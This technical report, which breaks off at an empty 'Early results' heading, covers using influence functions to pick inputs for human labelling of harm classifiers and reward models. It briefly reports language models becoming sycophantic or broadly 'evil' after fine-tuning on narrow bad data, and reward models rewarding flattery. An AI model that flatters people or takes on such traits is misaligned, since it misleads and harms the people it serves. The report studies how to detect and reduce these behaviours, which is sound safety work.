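# Using training-data influence to choose which inputs humans label for safety models

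## Why safety models need human labels and how the labels are chosen

Safety models are machine learning models that check or steer the behaviour of other AI systems. A harm classifier scores text or images for prohibited content such as threats or self-harm. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training uses these scores to push the language model toward responses people prefer. Both learn from labels, which are people's judgements of particular examples. Developers can't pay people to judge every example, so they have to choose which ones to have labelled.

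Choosing which inputs to label based on the model's current state is usually called active learning. Most active learning methods use only the model's output, for instance by picking the inputs for which that output is least certain. Another approach is to examine the training examples that the output depends on. Data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Many of them estimate influence, which is how much the model's output or loss would change if one training example were given more weight or removed. The proposal is to use influence to find outputs with weak, conflicting or mistaken support in the training data, and to send the corresponding inputs to human labellers.

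### What the two models learn from

A harm classifier takes a piece of content and returns one or more scores. The system in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks a user's prompt before it reaches a language model and returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict with a score for each category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an older example, an OpenAI moderation model with eight outputs. Five covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the other three covered the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the operator decides how high it must be before the system acts.

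OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the safety policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The written policy is not part of its input, so the classifier will not learn any part of the policy that the examples leave out.

Reward models learn from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe the usual construction, a language model with an extra layer on top that produces a single number, the reward r. Training minimises a loss that comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

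loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. If the chosen response has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the difference is 1, the probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller had clicked the wrong response, the difference would be −1, the probability about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is about 0.73 for the mistaken label and 0.27 for the correct one. So when a reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label on that pair changes the model more than a right one.

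The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so labellers can choose between the responses without scoring them. That choice is a judgement made under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable labellers may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### Why labels run short

Harmful content is rare in ordinary traffic, so most labels on random inputs go to harmless material. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky unsafe. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which covers search advertisements at Google, reports that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is inoffensive. Some of these advertisements are harmful only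 in context, such as one for a "Night Out Dress" that appears beside a search for graduation dresses for an eight-year-old.

Labels also go out of date. For *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu to study moderation of hostility between men and women. One policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of these posts, although their text stayed the same. A classifier trained on the old labels usually needs retraining after such a change, which requires new labels.

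Few reviewers have the right knowledge. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, built a dataset of online abuse against women and gender minorities in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Each language had two annotators and one expert who settled disagreements. All the annotators were women and native speakers from the regions concerned, and they received training on trauma before starting because reading such material can harm the reader. A wasted label therefore wastes money and also exposes an annotator to this material needlessly. Labels for reward models are scarce too, although the people who provide them don't need such rare knowledge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect and that some pairs matter more than others.

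Newer systems may need fewer labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input along with the content, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining the model, which weakens the argument that changing policies require new labels. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is costly to run over all of a platform's content. The system that Lu and colleagues propose avoids retraining by comparing each post with a library of past cases, but someone still has to revise the library's labels when the policy changes.

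Language models can write labels too. Kumar and colleagues trained a large "teacher" model partly on several thousand human-labelled borderline examples, a number they attributed to limited rating resources, and then used the teacher to label the far larger training set of a smaller model. In disputed cases that a panel of policy experts settled, their automated rater agreed with the panel more often than individual experts did, so human labels are not always more accurate. But the standard in that comparison was still human judgement, and when a teacher model labels billions of examples, an error in the few thousand human labels can be repeated in many of them.

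### One round of active learning

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts with a small labelled set, a large pool of unlabelled inputs and a budget. The developer trains the model on the labelled set, scores the pool with a selection rule, picks a batch and sends it to annotators. The developer then moves the batch from the pool into the labelled set and trains again. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the model has stopped changing.

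Markov and colleagues started in 2022 by training a classifier on 6,000 labelled examples from public data. They ran it over 500,000 inputs from OpenAI's production traffic, chose about 2,000 for people to label, added those to the training set and retrained. They went through this cycle three times. People saw only about 0.4% of the pool in each round, so the results depended heavily on how those inputs were chosen.

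Random selection gives every input in the pool the same chance of being chosen. It takes almost no computation and its batches resemble the traffic, so it is the baseline for more sophisticated rules. Its weakness is that rare harms are as rare in the batch as they are in the traffic.

Uncertainty sampling picks the inputs for which the model's prediction is least certain. For a harm classifier with scores from 0 to 1, these are the inputs with scores closest to 0.5. For a reward model, they are the response pairs for which the predicted preference is least certain, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these pairs have nearly equal rewards.

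Diversity sampling is meant to cover the full range of inputs in the pool. A common method is to group similar inputs into clusters and draw from different clusters. Another is to favour inputs unlike any that people have already labelled. Diversity sampling helps prevent a batch of 2,000 near-copies of one confusing sentence, which uncertainty sampling alone can easily produce.

Developers often mix these methods. Markov and colleagues combined a random sample with inputs that already scored high for some harm and inputs that scored near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used clustering alone to choose their first batch, of 50 or 100 items per language, and added uncertainty from the second batch on. That order makes sense, since a classifier's uncertainty is of little use before it has had relevant training. Over all rounds, their annotators labelled 3,022 items from a pool of about 19,000.

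### Checking old labels and collecting new ones

Humans can also relabel inputs that already have labels. Relabelling corrects different faults from labelling new inputs, though the literature often treats the two as one activity under a heading such as data quality.

Markov and colleagues did both, using separate methods. For relabelling, they periodically split their training set into halves, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not trained on. They flagged examples where the score disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited examples had wrong labels, annotators reviewed all the flagged examples again. This process adds no new inputs to the training set. Kumar and colleagues similarly had a team of experts review likely labelling errors, such as examples on which a preliminary model confidently contradicted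 the human label.

Influence applies directly to relabelling because every training example already has a label, which is needed to compute its loss. The influence formula uses the gradient of that loss, which describes how training on the example changes the model's parameters. Min and colleagues estimate how each existing preference pair influences the loss on a small reference set of labels they trust. Pairs that raise this loss may be mislabelled, so a person can check them again.

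An input in the pool has no label, so its loss cannot be computed. The model can still score it, and one can estimate which training examples that score depends on. But one cannot directly calculate how training on the input would affect the model, because the effect depends on which label it receives. Training on a sentence labelled "hateful" pushes the parameters in the opposite direction from training on the same sentence labelled "safe". A rule that uses influence to choose new inputs needs a way around this, such as guessing the label, averaging over the possible labels, or using a quantity that does not depend on the label.

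### The proposal and the outputs it looks for

The proposal joins work on attribution to work on active learning. In order, a developer would:

1. Train the safety model on the labels in hand.
2. Run the model over the pool and estimate, for each output, the influence of the training examples on it.
3. Turn those estimates into a measure of support, meaning how far the output rests on relevant, consistent training examples.
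4. Rank the pool so that poorly grounded outputs, the ones with little support, come first, and take as many inputs as the budget allows.
5. Have people label those inputs, and recheck existing labels where the fault seems to lie there.
6. Retrain, and compare the result with models that had the same number of new labels, chosen at random or by uncertainty.

Poor support in the training data makes an input a candidate for labelling, but it is an assumption that the label would improve the model. A string of random characters, for example, has no support in any training set, and a label for it would improve a harm classifier very little.

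Looking at support is useful because the same score can arise in different ways. Suppose two posts both score 0.5. Uncertainty sampling ranks them equally, but the first may have that score because the training set contains nothing like it, and the second because the training set contains many similar posts, half labeled "harmful" and half "safe". A new label helps in the first case, while in the second the existing labels should be checked.

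A dataset can have no examples of a particular kind of abuse, and rechecking old labels cannot fix that. The dataset of Zhang and colleagues has 87 Swahili items labeled "doxxing" (publishing someone's private details or threatening to), but none in Arabic or French. A classifier trained only on the French part would still score a French post that disclosed a woman's home address, but the score would be based on examples of other kinds of abuse.

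The same project had conflicting examples. The first batches showed that annotators disagreed about posts that insult men with slurs normally aimed at women. The team settled on a rule that such posts are gendered but usually not the kind of abuse they were collecting, then annotated the earlier items again. Without that second pass, similar posts could have kept opposite labels depending on when someone read them. Relabelling worked here because a rule could settle the disagreement. Where reasonable people still disagree, as they do over many preference pairs, relabelling may only replace one defensible label with another.

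The hardest case is when a model learns the wrong feature from a set of examples. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could score the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were undesired content. All 21 labels may well have been correct, in which case relabelling would not help. Uncertainty sampling would also miss the phrase if its score was high. The training set lacked harmless sentences about immigrants. Reward models can go wrong in a similar way when labellers favour longer or more flattering responses regardless of quality. Min and colleagues study these two biases, which also make individual labels wrong.

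Influence could miss this error too. The training examples that influence the score for "all immigrants." contain the same phrase, and most have the same label, so a measure based only on the examples' relevance and consistency could indicate strong support for a wrong answer. To catch the error, a developer needs something from outside the training set, such as a reference set that includes harmless uses of the phrase, or a person who reads the influential examples and notices what they have in common.

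## How the influence of a training example is estimated

A developer could measure how much an output depends on one training example by deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the two outputs. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and it takes one training run per example. Min and colleagues trained their reward models on 15,000 preference pairs, so testing every pair this way would have taken 15,000 runs. Influence functions estimate the same differences from the already trained model. They come from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used them to see how much a regression depended on single observations. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

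### Deriving the formula

Suppose a model has parameters θ and n training examples. Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n examples. Training finds the parameters at which R is lowest. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε and train again:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is the original model. With ε = 1/n the training set has a second copy of z, and with ε = −1/n it has lost z altogether. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

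∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ/dε + g = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The minus sign is there because extra weight on z moves the parameters toward lower loss on z. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement in directions where the average loss curves sharply, since moving in those directions would raise the loss on other examples. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

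Developers usually care about what the model does, not about its parameters. Let L_ref be the loss on a reference set of trusted labels, and g_ref its gradient. By the chain rule, the rate at which L_ref changes as z gains weight is

influence of z on L_ref = −g_refᵀ H⁻¹ g

The result is a single number. If it is positive, more weight on z raises the reference loss, so z is harmful as measured on the reference set; if it is negative, z helps. Multiplying the number by −1/n estimates how removing z would change the reference loss.

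Papers use different sign conventions for influence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign, so a positive score marks an example that supports the output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also reverses the sign, then rescales the scores across the training set. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) keeps the minus sign but measures the log-probability of a response instead of a loss, so positive again means helpful. A developer who mixed up the conventions would send the most useful labels back for rechecking. This report uses the convention of Koh and Liang and of Min and colleagues, in which positive influence on a loss is harmful.

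### A worked example

The formula is exact only for a tiny change in weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls it a "local reweighting analysis" for this reason. Removing an example is a larger change, and the formula's error can appear even in a model with one parameter.

Suppose the model y = θx is fitted to three training points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4), by minimizing the total of the loss ½(y − θx)² over the points. The fitted θ is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 9/6 = 1.5. Without the third point it is 5/5 = 1.0, so removing that point changes θ by −0.5.

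The gradient of the loss on the third point is −x(y − θx) = −(4 − 1.5) = −2.5, and the Hessian of the average loss is 6/3 = 2. So dθ/dε = 2.5/2 = 1.25, and multiplying by −1/3 gives an estimated change in θ of −0.417, or −2.5/6. This estimate has the right sign but is a sixth too small.

The shortfall arises because the estimate divides by the curvature of all three points, which is 6, although only 5 remains once the third point has gone. The share of the total curvature that one point contributes is its leverage, here 1/6. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives −0.417/(5/6) = −0.5, the exact answer. The same calculation works for the other two points:

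| Point removed | Gradient | Estimated change in θ | Leverage | Change on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | +0.083 | 1/6 | +0.1 |
| (2, 2) | 2.0 | +0.333 | 4/6 | +1.0 |
| (1, 4) | −2.5 | −0.417 | 1/6 | −0.5 |

The estimate ranks (1, 4) as the most influential point, but removing (2, 2) moves θ twice as far. The model fits (2, 2) fairly well partly because that point has pulled the line toward itself, so its gradient is small.

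For linear regression the correction is exact, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that every leave-one-out result can be computed from a single fit. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses the same identity in terms of errors. A point's error under the full model equals its error under a model trained without it, multiplied by one minus its leverage. For the point (1, 4), those errors are 2.5 and 3. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) proved that the standard estimate is too small by approximately the same factor in a wider class of models, including regularised logistic regression. The factor matters most when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, because leverages then stay large however much data there is.

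Predicting a change in loss adds a second error. Suppose the reference set has one point, (3, 3). At θ = 1.5, the loss on it is 1.125 and the gradient is 4.5, so the predicted change in loss from removing (1, 4) is 4.5 × (−0.417) = −1.875. Retraining without (1, 4) lowers θ to 1.0 and the reference loss to zero, a change of −1.125. The predicted fall is larger than the whole loss because the formula assumes a constant slope, while the loss curve flattens near its minimum.

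### The formula for harm classifiers and reward models

For logistic regression, the simplest kind of harm classifier, Koh and Liang write the formula out in full. Let the label y be +1 for harmful and −1 for safe, let x be the features of the text, and let p be the probability the model gives to the correct label. Then

influence = −(y_ref · y) × (1 − p_ref)(1 − p) × x_refᵀ H⁻¹ x

The first factor depends on whether the two labels agree. The second is large when the model does badly on both examples. The third measures how similar the two texts are, after using the Hessian to adjust for what the model already learns from the rest of the training data.

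Koh and Liang tested influence estimates on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They deleted 20 of the 24 young children from a training set of about 20,000 patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many other children. For one of those mistakes, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient. The three readmitted children pushed the model toward the error and the fourth pushed against it. Checking the model's coefficients would not have found the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. A harm classifier trained on only four posts in some dialect could fail in the same way.

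Reward models lead to almost the same formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes their training as logistic regression on reward differences. For a preference pair, let p be the probability the model gives to the choice the labeller made, and let d be the gradient of r(chosen) − r(rejected). The gradient of the preference loss is −(1 − p)d, so

influence of pair i on reference pair j = −(1 − p_j)(1 − p_i) × d_jᵀ H⁻¹ d_i

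If the labeller had clicked the other response, d_i would point the opposite way and 1 − p_i would become p_i, so a wrong label on a pair the model ranks correctly has more influence than the right one. The factor 1 − p is 0.5 when the two responses have equal rewards and approaches 1 when the model ranks the pair firmly against its label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore mistaken in stating that the factor is largest when the rewards are similar.

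Large influence is a reasonable sign of a wrong label, but only while the model still disagrees with the label. If a big reward model has trained long enough to memorise the wrong label, p_i is close to 1, so the influence of the mislabelled pair is close to zero.

The reference set determines which labels count as harmful. Min and colleagues point out that a reference set with short, good chosen responses will expose labels that favour length, and that one labelled by experts will expose labels that differ from the experts' judgement. A general reference set might not expose either kind.

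### Why a large network's Hessian cannot be inverted

The first obstacle is the size of the Hessian, H. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters and n training examples. Min and colleagues trained only a 42-million-parameter add-on to an 8-billion-parameter language model. The Hessian for the add-on alone would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries, or 7 petabytes at four bytes each.

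Even with unlimited storage, the inverse may not exist. The parameters of a large network can move in many directions without changing how well it fits the training data, and the loss has zero curvature in those directions. For example, if a reward model's last layer adds a constant to every reward, the constant cancels when the preference loss subtracts one reward from another, so the loss has no curvature in the direction that changes the constant.

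Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. This violates the derivation's assumption that the gradient is zero, and the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions. Inverting it would then make some harmful examples appear helpful.

The usual fix is to add damping and replace the Hessian H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. Damping adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If a direction has curvature 0.001, inverting the Hessian multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 1,000 without damping, but by only about 10 with λ = 0.1. G treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. It never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse.

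These repairs change what the estimate means. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* explains that the damped version approximates a different experiment, which starts from the trained model, adds weight to one example, and penalises any large change in the parameters or in the outputs on other examples. This experiment, the proximal Bregman response function, ignores what happened earlier in training. *Influence functions*, a plain-language guide to that paper, acknowledges that the method will miss an example's influence if the example mattered because it set off a sudden change early in training. The next section covers tests of whether the estimates still match retraining well enough to be useful.

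The product H⁻¹g_ref does not depend on the training example, so for a single reference set a developer can compute it once and multiply it by each training gradient. But measuring the support for each output in a pool requires a separate product for every pool input, and Markov and colleagues had 500,000 inputs in their pool. Methods differ greatly in how well they scale to that many products.

### What each approximation keeps

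The approximations differ mainly in how much curvature information they keep. Suppose a harm classifier has two parameters, one for a common insult and one for a rare slur. Thousands of examples constrain the first, so its curvature is 10, and few constrain the second, so its curvature is 0.1. A reference example contains both words and has gradient (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (2, 0) and B has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, which measures curvature, A scores 2 and B scores 1. With it, A scores 2/10 = 0.2 and B scores 1/0.1 = 10. Dropping the Hessian distorts influence estimates most for rare harms, where developers most need them.

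| Method | What stands in for the inverse Hessian | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | Alignment of two gradients in the final model | All curvature |
| TracIn | Nothing, at several checkpoints | Alignment during training, and the learning rate | Curvature, and the effect of one update on later ones |
| LiSSA | A long series of small corrections | Curvature across all parameters | Precision, since it stops early and samples the data |
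| DataInf | An average of inverses, one per training example | Some of the curvature visible in training gradients | How the examples' curvature adds up before inversion |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | Most curvature within a layer | Links between layers, and between a layer's inputs and its gradients |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with remeasured scales | A better scale for each direction in a layer | Links between layers |
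| TRAK, TrackStar | A small matrix for compressed gradients | Approximate dot products, easy to store and reuse | Detail lost in compression |
| SOURCE, MAGIC | Nothing; they follow the updates themselves | The path the training run took | Cheap reuse across many outputs |

Gradient similarity is the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient, without the Hessian. Leaving out the Hessian can make harmful training examples appear helpful, as Koh and Liang showed with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. But many of them hurt, because they looked unlike the test image and made its shape seem less typical of a 7.

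TracIn instead starts from the effect of a single training step. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η times the gradient of the loss on z, where η is the learning rate. This changes the loss on a reference example by about −η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn sums these estimated changes over the steps that used z and reverses the sign. Sindlinger and colleagues use only the final checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to gradient similarity.

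LiSSA approximates H⁻¹v for some gradient v without computing H in full. It starts with r = v and repeats the update r ← v + (I − H)r. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, r would go from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. Each repetition estimates Hr from a small batch of training data. LiSSA keeps the curvature of the whole network, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that an accurate answer often takes thousands of repetitions, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process must be repeated for each new output.

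DataInf, the method Min and colleagues build on, has a formula with no repetition:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) × the sum over training examples of [I − vvᵀ / (λ + vᵀv)]

Here v is the gradient of one training example, and each term in the sum is, up to the factor 1/λ, the exact inverse of that example's own curvature plus damping. DataInf averages these inverses, whereas the exact calculation averages the curvatures before adding damping and inverting. For example, with λ = 1 and two examples of curvature 1 and 9, DataInf gives 0.3 and the exact calculation gives about 0.17. This approximation lets influence be computed using only dot products between gradients. Min and colleagues also compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000 by shuffling it, applying a random projection and summing the values in equal-sized bins.

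K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of a network to approximate the curvature matrix. In each layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these vectors vary independently and that different layers don't interact, so it can store one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients, and invert them separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one in another pass over the data, which removes part of the error from assuming independence.

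The estimate also depends on which layers are included. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but held the attention layers fixed and counted only influence through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also counted influence only through selected layers. An example that acted mostly through attention would appear less influential than it was.

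TRAK and TrackStar compress gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve dot products, and estimate curvature from the compressed gradients. A developer computes each training example's short vector once and reuses it for every output, which a large pool requires. TrackStar builds its curvature matrix from the gradients of both the training examples and the outputs under study, and gives less weight to directions that nearly all those outputs share. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reduces storage further by keeping one bit for each projected value. Sindlinger and colleagues combine K-FAC and compression in one step.

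SOURCE and MAGIC follow the training run instead of assuming that it ended at a minimum. Let s be the sensitivity of the parameters to extra weight on z. In plain gradient descent, each update changes it by the rule

s ← (I − ηH)s − ηg

where H and g are the Hessian and the gradient at that step. The last term is the new push from z, and the first carries earlier pushes forward. If training continues until s stops changing, the rule gives s = −H⁻¹g, the classical formula. If one drops ηH, earlier pushes persist unchanged and the result is close to TracIn. Following the run therefore covers models that stopped early, which the classical formula does not. Sindlinger and colleagues expect such methods to match leave-one-out retraining more closely, but left them out of their tests because they scale poorly to many outputs.

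*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses another method that avoids the inverse, and applies it to reward models. It samples many sets of parameters near the trained ones to estimate how giving each preference pair more weight would change the loss on each part of a benchmark. It then uses these estimates to calculate the weights that should produce a desired change, and retrains the model with them.

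Compressed gradients and K-FAC look most practical for the proposal because both handle many outputs and keep some curvature information. LiSSA and the methods that follow the training run are suited to a few outputs that deserve close study.

### Choosing the output to measure

The derivation also works if the measured loss is replaced by any number f that depends smoothly on the parameters, with the gradient of f in place of g_ref. This matters here because an unlabelled pool input has a score but no loss.

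For a harm classifier, the natural score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which the last layer outputs before the sigmoid converts it into the probability p. For a reward model, it is the difference between the rewards of two responses. The reward of a single response is less suitable because preference data don't determine its absolute level.

One could instead assume that the model's answer is correct and measure the loss on it, but this distorts comparisons between inputs. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives its answer. This multiplier falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. If two outputs with these probabilities depended equally on the training data, the more confident one would show a fiftieth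 of the other's influence, and a developer looking for weak support would send it to labellers unnecessarily.

Yu and colleagues also replace the usual loss with log-odds, but in the training gradients, where the effect is larger. They trained a language model on invented facts and then looked for the documents it had learned each fact from. In one case, the right document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the usual loss and first with log-odds. The usual loss had given almost no weight to the few words that stated the fact, because the model had come to predict them confidently. Averaging over a whole document also diluted the effect of those words, and scoring each document by its top ten words helped. In one test, the method recovered 1% of the correct documents with neither change, 30% with the top words alone, 35% with log-odds alone and 100% with both.

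A harm classifier usually has one label per text, so the substitution would only remove the factor 1 − p from each training example. The result would no longer estimate the effect of more training on that example, because training uses the loss, and with that loss, examples the model already fits change the model little. It would indicate which examples carry the same information as the output. That seems closer to support, but the search for harmful labels should keep the factor.

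A developer can also compare a sentence with a near-copy that differs only in the property of interest, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, and subtract a training example's influence on one from its influence on the other. For example, the classifier of Markov and colleagues wrongly scored the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. A developer could compare that phrase with "all engineers." and look for the training examples whose influence on the two differs most. Influence that comes from shared features, such as the length of the phrase or the word "all", would largely cancel out.

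### Normalising the gradients

Some training examples have very large gradients, often because they are unusual or the model fits them badly. Their dot products with almost any other gradient are large, so they can rank as the most influential examples for every output. Dividing each dot product by the length of the training example's gradient prevents this.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides each score by the length of the training gradient, measured with the EK-FAC curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues multiply both gradients by H^(−1/2), which splits the inverse Hessian equally between them, and then take the cosine similarity of the results. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses the cosine similarity of the two gradients at the last checkpoint, without using curvature.

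Whether to normalise training gradients depends on the purpose. A gradient's length is part of the example's real effect, and a wrong label tends to increase it. Normalising removes that extra length, so it would weaken a search for mislabelled pairs. It is more useful for finding examples that teach the model much the same thing as a given output would. Normalising the output's gradient doesn't change the order of training examples for any one output, but it affects comparisons between outputs, which the proposal uses to rank the pool.

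### Concept Influence

The training examples that influence a single flattering response may share its topic or wording but have nothing to do with flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) therefore measures influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the model's output.

Inside a network, each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in this space along which the activations move when some trait is present, for example by training a simple linear classifier, known as a probe, on them. The strength of the concept for an input x is then f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the activations. Using this as the measured output gives

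influence of z on the concept = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g

With this sign, a positive value means that more weight on z strengthens the concept. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus.

The researchers mainly tested Concept Influence on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. They fine-tuned it on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic, depending on the dataset. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by influence on an "evil" direction, removed the top-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had another language model score the result. On all four datasets, Concept Influence reduced the trait more than ordinary influence did.

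The choice of measured output can change the ranking of training examples a great deal. In one case, the model had answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence traced the answer to training data on legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to material on slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the bad half of the dataset. Both methods used the same training gradients and curvature, yet their scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

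The case for the full formula is weaker than the case for using a concept. Kowal and colleagues show that dropping the Hessian and simplifying further reduces the formula to a comparison of activations, which measures how much further a training response lies along v than the response the model would have given anyway. A cruder version uses only the training response. Neither shortcut needs parameter gradients, and the cruder one ran about 20 times faster. The comparison of activations beat Concept Influence when the trait was sycophancy and the data were opinions or medical advice. The cruder version sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, which looked nothing like the behaviour being tested, but it gave the best result on a real dataset of conversations. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset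 (67) and a lower "evil" score (0.8, compared with 2.3).

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on models that write text, so it is unclear how well it would work on safety models. It may add little for a harm classifier when the concept is the harm itself. The classifier's last layer already computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of activations, so those weights are a concept direction, and measuring along them is nearly the same as measuring the log-odds. A narrower concept, such as threats phrased as jokes, could be more useful, but finding its direction would require labelled examples.

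A reward model can represent flattery strongly and still give it a low reward. If a developer ranks preference pairs by how much they strengthen the model's direction for flattery, the pairs that trained it to give flattery a low reward can therefore rank near the top, alongside pairs from labellers who liked being flattered. To separate the two, the developer would also have to measure the reward, for instance as the gap in reward between a flattering response and a plain one with the same content.

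## How accurate influence estimates are on large models

Every influence method that runs on a large model is an approximation, so researchers check its estimates against the results of retraining, examples whose role they already know, or the effect of changing the data. A method can do well on one check and badly on another.

### What an estimate can be checked against

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct check, because it measures the change that the classical formula estimates. Researchers do it for a sample of examples and usually compare the true effects with the estimates by Spearman rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both rank the examples in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

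The linear datamodelling score uses larger changes to the training set. The researcher draws many random subsets, trains a model on each, and records an output of each model, such as its loss on one reference example. The prediction for a subset S is the sum of the estimated influences of its members:

prediction(S) = Σ influence(z), over all z in S

The score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded losses across the subsets, which researchers average over many reference examples. Suppose training examples a, b, c and d have estimated influences of +3, +1, −1 and −2 on the loss. Adding these up gives predictions of 4, 1 and −3 for the subsets {a, b}, {a, d} and {c, d}. If the models trained on these subsets have losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the predictions rank the highest loss correctly but swap the other two, so the score is 0.5. *Scaling Influence Functions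 in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* computed the score for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using 100 subsets that each held half the data.

Retrieval tests use training examples that the researcher already knows are the source of some behaviour, such as the only documents that state an invented fact. The researcher then checks whether these examples appear near the top of the influence ranking.

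In an intervention test, the researcher deletes, upweights or rewrites the top-ranked examples, retrains the model, and compares the result with that of doing the same to randomly chosen examples. This check is the most similar to what a developer does with labels.

The checks can disagree even when the estimates are exact. Suppose a harm classifier learns a slur from nine posts. Removing one changes almost nothing because eight remain, so an exact leave-one-out estimate would be close to zero for each post, and all nine might rank too low to pass a retrieval test. Yet deleting all nine would change the classifier's score a great deal.

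### Early results

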